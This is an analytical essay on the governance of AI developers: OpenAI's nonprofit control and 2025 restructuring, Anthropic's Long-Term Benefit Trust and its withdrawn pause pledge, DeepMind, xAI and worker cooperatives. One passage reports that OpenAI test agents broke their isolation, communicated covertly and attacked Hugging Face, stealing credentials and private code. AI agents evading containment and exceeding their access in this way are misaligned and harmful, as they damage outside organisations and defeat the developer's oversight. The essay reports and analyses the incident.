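The nonprofit would bear the whole cost of the delay. Its claim would shrink from $20bn to $10bn, leaving it about $9.5bn worse off after allowing for the lower risk. In the gamble, too, a nonprofit that receives the returns above a $60bn cap expects $120bn from the reckless plan and nothing from the safe one. If it holds the control rights and wants to build up its endowment, the cap has moved the temptation from investors, who can't make the decision, to the nonprofit, which can. Choosing the safe plan then depends on the nonprofit caring enough about its mission to turn the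 money down.

A cap on investors' returns also doesn't limit a chief executive's salary, fame or desire to build the most powerful model first. If Trout is right that the leaders of some AI companies care more about winning than money, those leaders would take the gamble under any of these caps.

Investors also have a reason to get rid of a cap that works. With a $60bn cap they can expect at most $50bn, but they could expect $150bn if they first removed the cap and then gambled. To get the cap dropped, they could offer the nonprofit a large share of the difference or threaten to withhold the next round of funding.

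## OpenAI's change from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI capped its investors' returns from 2019 to 2025, and a nonprofit controlled the company throughout. In those years OpenAI grew from a research laboratory with hardly any products into a business worth about $500bn. No other developer provides as direct a test of whether a safety structure survives when large sums are at stake.

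### A nonprofit that needed investors

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. They wanted to develop AI for everyone's benefit without having to earn a financial return, and the organisation's legal documents ruled out running it for private gain. Donors pledged $1bn but gave only about $130m.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said its main duty was to humanity and promised to minimise conflicts of interest that could interfere with that duty. It also promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would build AGI within two years.

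OpenAI's research soon cost more than donors would give. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a capped-profit company to raise money from investors, and most of the staff moved there.

The nonprofit's board governed the company, and investors had no vote on who sat on the board. In its agreement with investors, the company put the mission ahead of profit and advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of directors could own a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

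The nonprofit kept little besides these legal rights, while the company had the staff, the customers and Microsoft's investment. The nonprofit's spending fell from $51m in 2018 to $3.3m in 2019, according to Telemundo Nebraska's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, and in 2024 it received $4,433 in contributions. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, warned that tax filings are a poor guide to how far OpenAI's activities served its charitable purpose. Still, the nonprofit clearly had no large income of its own.

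### Five days in November 2023

In the autumn of 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy. Any four members could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors or staff.

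On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors fired Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that evening. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The only reason the board gave publicly was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

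Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing the directors to bring Altman back. The directors refused, and on Sunday night they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow the two men unless the directors resigned. Microsoft had assured the employees of jobs. Sutskever signed too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

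Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up the following July.

The directors kept their legal right to choose a chief executive, but they could not make 700 employees work for the one they chose. Many employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86bn, roughly three times its value early that year, and Sam Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Microsoft already had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it, so the employees' threat to move there was credible.

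The directors could have held out. Toner reportedly told executives that the company's collapse could be consistent with its mission. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would probably have continued much the same work at an investor-owned company that no nonprofit controlled.

It is hard to say how much the share sale mattered to the employees. Many also admired Altman or resented the board's refusal to explain itself, and some later said colleagues had pressured them to sign. Whatever their motives, employees with no vote had decided who ran the company, which also matters for proposals to give workers ownership.

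### Why the directors acted

Later testimony added some detail to the board's complaint about Altman's candour. In a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the outside directors, in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the evidence came from Murati.

People still dispute whether safety concerns led to the dismissal. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. She also said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Taylor replied that an outside review had not found safety concerns to be a motive.

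The law firm WilmerHale conducted that review for the new board, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, published in March 2024, the previous directors removed Altman because trust between them and him had broken down, not because of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also faulted them for acting hastily, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

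The new board chose the firm and released only a summary, so outsiders can't check how the firm weighed the evidence. But the review's finding doesn't flatly contradict Toner. Directors who stop believing their chief executive can't oversee safety, even if no particular product worries them. If the review is right about the motive, the events of November 2023 tested only whether the nonprofit could dismiss a chief executive it distrusted, so they don't show whether it could stop a release it thought dangerous. Employees might have taken the nonprofit's side in that case.

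### Safety work after Altman's return

Four months before the dismissal, OpenAI had announced a team, led by Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. Because this was a fixed amount, its share of the total would shrink as the company acquired more computing power. If the total tripled every year, for example, the share would fall to about 2% after two years.

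Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. As Fortune (2024) reported, Leike accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products" and said he had long disagreed with its leaders about priorities. He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Former staff told reporters the team had never received anything close to the 20%.

Altman accepted that OpenAI had a lot more to do. That summer, after US senators asked about the pledge, OpenAI replied that it had always meant the 20% to cover safety work across the whole company over several years, rather than one team's work. This is a looser promise than the original announcement, which concerned a specific research problem. The reply included no figures that would let outsiders check whether OpenAI had kept either version.

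John Schulman, a co-founder, also left in August, joining Anthropic to concentrate on alignment. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, left in October, and OpenAI dissolved his team too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term risks of AGI had left. Researchers leave for many reasons and may do equally useful safety work elsewhere, but the nonprofit had no safety staff of its own, so its directors depended on the company's.

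Employees' shares also affected what outsiders could learn about OpenAI. In May 2024 journalists revealed that the company had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, said the company had never taken anyone's shares, and dropped the terms.

That month OpenAI also set up a Safety and Security Committee of the board. Altman, the chief executive, was one of the committee's four original members (OpenAI, 2024), so he would have helped supervise his own decisions. In September he left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee gained the power to delay a release.

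### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

Meanwhile OpenAI needed far more money. Investors who put in $6.6bn in October 2024 could reportedly reclaim it if the company did not change its structure within two years. The following March, the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40bn, but could halve that if OpenAI did not reorganise by the end of 2025. These terms let investors press for the removal of the caps without needing a vote on the board.

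In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would receive shares and use them to fund charitable work. OpenAI argued that investors providing such large sums wanted ordinary shares, and that a richer nonprofit could do more good.

The plan needed the cooperation of public officials. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in that state.

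Former employees, nonprofits and labour leaders urged the two attorneys general to intervene. In May 2025, after discussions with both offices, OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control, but it still rejected much of the criticism. Later that month, in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the company's lawyers accused one group of petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus.

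### The terms of October 2025

The final deal restored most of the control that the December 2024 plan would have ended, but not the caps:

| | Capped-profit company (2019) | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Its board governs the company | No special control | It appoints all the directors, and its committee can halt releases |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | Everything above the caps | Shares, with the number still to settle | About 26%, with a right to more if the share price rises enough |
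| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| Directors' duty on safety | Mission before profit | Balance the mission against other interests | Mission only |

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up a potentially very large claim. Once the old caps had taken effect, it would have received all of the next $1,000bn, whereas a 26% stake would give it $260bn. It also has a right to additional shares if the price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*. In exchange, it immediately got a stake worth about $130bn, while the old claim would have paid nothing unless OpenAI's profits became enormous.

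The most important safety condition, set out in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), is that OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests. Directors of a public benefit corporation usually balance the two.

In the earlier release example, a foundation with 26% of the shares would lose about $1bn by waiting, while outsiders would avoid $14bn of expected damage. The foundation would wait if it weighed harm to outsiders even a tenth as heavily as its own losses. Under the rule, directors must ignore the $1bn.

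The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and it can require extra precautions. Its chair must not sit on the company's board but may attend that board's meetings and see its papers. The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if they disagree.

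Bonta's office meets OpenAI's leaders regularly and can take disputes over the agreement to a court in San Francisco. The office must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or a weakening of its special shares, but the notice requirement doesn't give it the power to veto either one. The Foundation's board may also decide to give up those shares, in which case the Foundation would lose control of the company.

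Some of the other protections are weaker than they look. Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, but Not For Private Gain, the campaign that opposed the original plan, points out that others can dismiss them too. The two boards have mostly the same members, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says they largely defer to Altman. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

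A parallel deal with Microsoft removed the board's sole power to declare that OpenAI had reached AGI, which would have ended Microsoft's rights to newer technology. Under the 2025 terms, an expert panel had to verify any such declaration. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

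Critics also noticed that the nonprofit's latest tax return omitted the word "safely" from its description of the mission. Fortune (2026) found the word in every earlier filing. I don't think the omission means much, because the legal mission is the one in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and the agreement with California did not change that mission.

### The first year of the new structure

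Musk's lawsuit, which sought to remove Altman and undo the conversion, went to trial in the spring of 2026. In May, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The verdict removed a threat to the new structure but did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose.

The trial also produced the best evidence that the safety committee can affect decisions. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for model delays, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026) welcomes this but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee stepped in. A two-day delay over missing paperwork would be much weaker evidence than a two-month delay over a dangerous test result.

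In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain's account draws on OpenAI's technical report, among other sources. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. OpenAI staff noticed messages between agents in May but did not understand their significance. On 27 June, responders connected suspicious activity to a test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. Around 700 agents then took part in the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

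The power to halt a release could not help here, because OpenAI had not released the models. The committee also oversees how the company develops models, so it could have stepped in earlier if it had known about the warning signs. Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to establish whether it knew. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them supervise the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

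The attack doesn't prove that another owner would have done better. Anthropic's and Meta's models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, though Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's case the most serious.

In July two bank chiefs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company. Both banks are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connected the appointments with a possible stock market listing. In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, to its board and safety committee. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. His appointment met the attorneys general's requirement for a second director who serves only the nonprofit, about six weeks before the deadline.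 The *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics, counts two such directors out of eleven and calls that the bare minimum.

In November, California sued the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, after assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. No court has ruled on the allegations.

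OpenAI filed for a stock market listing in June, but Altman put it off, citing safety. Garfinkle (2026) pointed out in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that investors who had put in more than $180bn were still waiting for a way to cash out. In November, Brockman said he expected the company to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

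A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the company generally needs the Foundation's written approval to create new shares that can vote on directors. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to confirm that the committee's powers, which rest partly on a contract the public has not seen, would also continue after a listing.

### Failure or bad design

Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit business since at least November 2023. There is a good case for this. The board used its strongest power, firing the chief executive, only once, and three of the four directors who did so lost their seats within days. Two years later, the caps on investors' returns were gone too. On this reading, the structure failed under the pressure of large sums of money, and the nonprofit's goals did not guide the people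 making decisions. The episode is weaker evidence about whether a nonprofit would want more caution than investors, because the outside review found that the directors had not acted over product safety.

A more forgiving explanation is that the structure was badly designed. The nonprofit had control rights but no independent money, reliable information or staff. Money alone would not have saved the directors in 2023, since no plausible endowment could have matched the shares that employees stood to lose. Better information might have, because directors with their own investigators could have checked the complaints about Altman before acting and given employees a fuller explanation afterwards. If this is right, the premise that an owner's wishes influence decisions can hold only if the owner can find out what is happening inside the company.

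I find the second explanation more convincing, although the 2025 settlement seems to have repeated part of the mistake. It gave the safety committee strong powers and a claim on the company's resources, but a year later there was still no sign that the committee had staff to use them.

The attorneys general recovered something the nonprofit's own board had been willing to give up. They could do this because OpenAI was a charity and wanted their consent to a large transaction. If it had started as an ordinary company, they would have had no charitable assets to protect. They may have less leverage now that the transaction is complete. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to investor-owned companies.

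## Public benefit corporations and independent trusts at other labs

Two attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because a charity controlled it. Anthropic, DeepMind and xAI had investors from the start, so their founders had to protect their aims in other ways. Anthropic combined public benefit status with a trust. xAI adopted a similar legal status without a trust, and later dropped that status. DeepMind sold itself to Google and spent years trying to regain some independence.

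### What Delaware asks of directors

Section 362 of Delaware's corporation law, reproduced in Justia's *2021 Delaware Code* (2021), requires a public benefit corporation to balance its stockholders' interests, the interests of the people it affects, and its stated public purpose, but does not rank or weight the three.

Another section protects the directors who do the balancing. They meet their duty if their decision is informed, free of personal conflicts of interest, and one that a person of sound judgment could approve. They owe no duty to the members of the public who stand to benefit.

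In the earlier release example, waiting for more tests costs investors $4bn and spares outsiders $14bn of expected damage. The directors of a public benefit corporation could wait, and an investor who sued them would very probably lose. But the law doesn't require them to wait. They could release the model on the grounds that delay would hurt investors and customers, and a court would probably accept that.

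Directors of ordinary companies can also delay a product, since courts rarely second-guess business decisions. Public benefit status matters more when somebody offers to buy the company, because it gives directors more freedom to refuse. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter, an ordinary company, in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to run it, he said, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to stockholders because it was so far above their advisers' valuation.

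Only stockholders can sue over the balancing duty. According to Counsel Stack's *Delaware § 367*, they must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, $2m of stock is enough when that is less than 2%. At the $1.5 trillion valuation investors expected for Anthropic, 2% would be $30bn, so the listing cut the threshold by a factor of 15,000. Campaigners could raise $2m, but to sue on the company's behalf they would normally need to have owned shares when it made the disputed decision. They would also face a court inclined to defer to the directors.

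A public benefit corporation must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years. The Delaware Code doesn't require it to publish the report or have a third party certify its performance, though its certificate of incorporation may. Since 2020, a simple majority of the voting stock has been enough to give up the status, unless the certificate requires a larger majority.

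Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that public benefit corporation status lets directors consider the public's interests but doesn't make them answerable to the public. Stockholders can still elect, remove and sue them. Anthropic created the trust to give most directors someone else to answer to.

### The trustees and the directors they choose

Anthropic's trust holds a special class of the company's stock, called Class T. It has seats for five trustees, who cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the company.

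Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, was the only one of the five original trustees still serving in October 2026. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Lichtenberg lists the other trustees at that time as Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September.

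Under the original plan, the trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three. The board now has seven seats, and the trust fills four. It has chosen Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent; Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Directors chosen by the trust became a majority when Narasimhan was appointed in April 2026.

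The majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, and according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust had still not replaced him on 7 October, more than four months later, although it had the right to a majority. His departure left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break most ties.

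None of the four came from AI safety research. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Directors with their backgrounds may be good at spotting a badly run company or a chief executive who hides things, but they would need expert help to judge whether a model's test results were alarming.

### Who can overrule the trust

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers, described three ways to change the arrangement. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders, or with the directors if the trust had not yet gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees, with the required majority rising over time. The lawyers called this last route a failsafe that protects stockholders.

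Critics objected to the failsafe. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The argument was hard to answer because the trust agreement was not public. In October 2026, loops found no override in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished.

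Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its stock market filing in June 2026 and published the prospectus on 26 October. The filing disclosed more about the structure as well as changes to it. The main change is the seven co-founders' Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before.

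The founders' share also lets them fill the three board seats the trust does not control. A representative of the larger investors used to hold one of these seats, under a right Anthropic created in 2023. The trust and the founders can now elect the whole board between them, which protects the company from impatient shareholders but leaves the founders answerable to fewer people.

On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders would need the employees' help to overrule the trust. Employees receive their own class of stock, Class E, which pays nothing and votes only on certain matters, so a staff revolt like the one at OpenAI in 2023 could go through a formal vote. Needing the employees' support at least stops the founders from weakening the trust on their own, and a workforce that cares about safety might refuse.

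The founders' share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower. The trust is weakest while the founders still run Anthropic, but its share has no expiry date, so it would become the strongest single force at the company once theirs lapsed.

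The trust agreement lets the company sue trustees who neglect their duty, and gives the same right to groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention no such right for the public, although the trust exists partly for the public's benefit. If the trust were a charity, an attorney general could sue on the public's behalf.

### What the trustees know and what they can stop

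The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. Anthropic may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. It must also warn the trust before certain major actions, which, according to loops, include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares.

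This is a better position than OpenAI's nonprofit directors had in 2023, when they depended on what executives chose to tell them. But a right to request information helps trustees only if they know what to ask for. OpenAI staff saw messages between runaway agents weeks before the attack on Hugging Face but did not understand what the messages meant. A trustee who asked for a summary of the month's safety problems might never have heard about the messages.

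Unlike the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, Anthropic's trust has no clear power over releases. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic says in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), said he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer even to the board on release decisions.

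Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. To stop a launch, it would most likely act through the directors. Trustees who thought a model too dangerous could urge their four directors to block its launch and replace any who refused. The directors could then overrule the chief executive or dismiss him. This would have to happen before the launch, and it could easily turn into a fight like the one at OpenAI.

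Nobody has publicly identified a decision that Anthropic's trust changed. The trust has chosen directors, and it may have given advice in private. Directors may also behave differently because they know the trust can remove them. Anthropic has made costly choices, such as refusing in early 2026 to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. But its executives led that dispute, and their own views are enough to explain the refusal.

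Anthropic never meant the trust to intervene often. It expected the trustees to focus on extreme events, for instance by making sure that managers had reason to test for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first. A long period without intervention is therefore consistent with the trust either working well or being powerless. The best test so far is what happened to Anthropic's most important safety promise.

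### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger precautions for more dangerous models. The company promised to pause training or withhold a model if its precautions weren't sufficient for the model's capabilities.

Anthropic loosened the policy as its models improved. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 under its third level of precautions, it narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer had to cover theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said it was clarifying which threats the level was meant to stop, but critics pointed out that the company had weakened the standard just before having to meet it.

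In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Its new policy separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the industry should do, and commits it to publishing safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that nobody would benefit if the company stopped while its competitors carried on. Anthropic also found that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped, and it thought one company could not manage the strictest precautions alone.

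The earlier calculation with eight developers shows the extent to which Kaplan's argument holds. If one developer stops altogether, the chance of at least one accident falls from 21.6% to 19.2%. This small gain disappears if the other seven hurry and their risks rise from 3% to about 3.4% each.

But the argument would have been just as strong in 2023, when Anthropic already had rivals. A promise to pause is most useful when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew its promise at that point. Chris Painter of METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without ever triggering a warning.

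The policy had required the board to consult the trust about changes, but not to obtain its consent. The trust did not preserve the promise, and outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees agreed with Kaplan or objected and lost, because the trust does not publish its advice.

Anthropic has since kept the same position. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but will accept other measures to slow the most advanced AI only if the whole industry does. A trust that shared this view would not make Anthropic stop alone.

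### Two protections that did not last

DeepMind's founders asked for safeguards when Google bought their London laboratory in 2014. Google agreed to set up an ethics board and reportedly promised not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. It never publicly named the board's members.

DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure because they thought no single company should control an AI as powerful as the one they hoped to build. One of their proposals used a legal form common among British charities. Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting the independence they wanted. Instead, a council of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI research group, and in 2025 it dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons.

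DeepMind had little leverage to win independence from Google, which already owned it and paid for its staff and computers. In 2019 its parent company also waived about £1.1bn of DeepMind's debt. The founders could threaten to resign, but Google would keep the laboratory. They would have had far more leverage before the sale, when they could have made independence a condition.

Losing the argument did not necessarily make DeepMind less safe. Alphabet can pay for a much larger accident than an independent laboratory could, so it has more to lose from one. An independent DeepMind would also have had to find billions of dollars elsewhere, perhaps from less patient investors. But the founders lost the chance to refuse if Google wanted to do something they thought dangerous.

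xAI gave up its protection without a public argument. Musk founded the company in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the Delaware form. By May 2024 it had ended that status, but it made no announcement, and reporters found the change in state records only in August 2025. Musk had first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission a few weeks before xAI dropped its own legal commitment to the public. SpaceX, another company Musk controls, absorbed xAI in February 2026 and raised $75bn when it went public in June, according to CBS News.

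Dropping public benefit status may have changed very little at xAI, since Musk was in charge before and after, which is a reason to doubt that the status does much when one person controls both the company and the vote to abandon it. No trust, charity or public official had to agree to the change. Stokel-Walker reports that changes to Anthropic's structure, by contrast, need substantial agreement from several parties.

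### Who pays the guardians and the company

Anthropic's trustees do not own its shares, so they don't personally lose money if a launch is delayed. Each founder, by contrast, owns about 240 million shares, roughly 1.4% of the company, which would be worth about $21bn at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their financial motive but not their desire to win.

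Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic lost $567m on its operations in the third quarter of 2026 and had committed to buying $895.4bn of computing power. Rijo (2026) also found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30bn of funding to revenue targets.

Google's shares in Anthropic mostly carry no votes, but this agreement gives Google influence without them. If Anthropic missed a target because it held back a model, it could lose funding as well as sales. Directors who answered to the trust would still have to find that money elsewhere, much as DeepMind's founders would have.

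The trust also depends on Anthropic for its resources. With an endowment, it could hire its own investigators. Anthropic has put about 5% of its shares, worth some $75bn at the same valuation, into a fund for public benefit, but a trust funded by those shares would gain from a successful launch, as the OpenAI Foundation does. A fixed sum in cash would avoid tying the trust's income to the share price. Even $1bn, invested at 4% a year, would pay for $40m of independent testing annually.

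## Cooperatives owned by workers, customers or member firms

A cooperative gives its members both control and a claim on the profit, whereas a trust like Anthropic's gives control to people with no claim on the profit. Members work for the business, buy from it, or run companies that depend on it, so they often suffer when it is careless. This gives them a reason for caution that outside investors lack.

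The harm a cooperative's owners can suffer depends on whether they are its workers, customers or member firms. Workers who own a sawmill can lose fingers if the saws have no guards. Customers who own a savings bank suffer if it treats them badly or fails. Member firms that own a clearing house, a business that guarantees trades between them, have to pay when another member goes bankrupt.

An AI accident could hurt people who are not workers, customers or member firms of the developer. If somebody used a model to help release a pathogen, most of the victims would never have worked for the developer or bought anything from it. The members of a 5,000-person worker cooperative would be in danger too, but they make up less than a millionth of the world's population.

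### Five thousand owners and one launch

Suppose 5,000 staff own equal shares of the $300bn developer in the earlier release example, so each has $60m on paper. Waiting for more tests would cost each of them $2m but save each $1.2m by cutting the chance of an accident by two percentage points. If they thought like investors, they would vote to release the model.

But investors can spread their money over many companies, while these workers have nearly all of theirs in one. Suppose each worker has another $1m in the bank and minds every halving of their wealth equally. An accident that bankrupted the company would take them from $61m to $1m, which is almost six halvings. These workers would wait, because removing a 2% risk of that loss is worth about 0.12 of a halving, while losing $2m for certain is equivalent to only about 0.05 of one.

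The same fear could also make them hurry, because they would also be left with $1m if a rival took the whole market during the delay. Waiting stops being worthwhile once it raises the chance of that by a little more than one percentage point, and people in a race could easily believe that it does. When Sam Altman's dismissal put a lucrative share sale in doubt in 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided against the board, though money may not have been their main reason.

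Conscience might influence a vote by members more than it would a board's decision. Waiting would spare outsiders $14bn of expected damage, or $2.8m for each of the 5,000 members, and would cost each member a net $0.8m. A member who cared about strangers' losses 30% as much as their own would prefer to wait. A single vote also hardly ever decides the result, so members can vote for caution without expecting to lose much by it, but this also gives them little reason to study the test results first.

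The legal form affects how strong the temptation is. The California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Promote Ownership by Workers for Economic Recovery (POWER) Act* (2025) notes that shares in a worker cooperative do not rise in value. A successful launch would therefore raise members' pay, perhaps enormously, but would not give each of them $60m in stock. Members who planned to leave in three years would still want the extra pay soon, and would lose no money from an accident in the fourth year.

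### Injuries at employee-owned companies

Worker ownership is easier to test in the plywood cooperatives of the Pacific Northwest, because many of the owners worked in the mills. *Safety, Productivity and the Social Relations in Production* (Grunberg, 1986) compared ten of these cooperatives with four conventional firms. The cooperatives had worse accident records, but Grunberg attributed the difference to reporting, because cooperatives tended to over-report accidents while conventional firms tended to under-report them.

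In a later study, *The Relationship of Employee Ownership and Participation to Workplace Safety*, Grunberg, Moore and Greenberg (1996) surveyed 1,285 workers in the wood products industry. They worked at cooperatives, unionized conventional firms, non-union conventional firms, or companies with an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP), a retirement fund that holds the employer's shares on behalf of its staff. On various measures of safety, the cooperatives and ESOP companies did no better than the conventional firms, or did worse.

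Grunberg and colleagues linked these results to the employee-owned firms' precarious finances. A mill close to failing may put off repairs whoever owns it. Kardas (1997) replied in *Employee Ownership, Participation and Workplace Safety*, questioning some of their assumptions and warning against treating employee ownership as proof that workers have much say. The warning is particularly relevant to ESOPs, where staff usually do not elect the company's directors.

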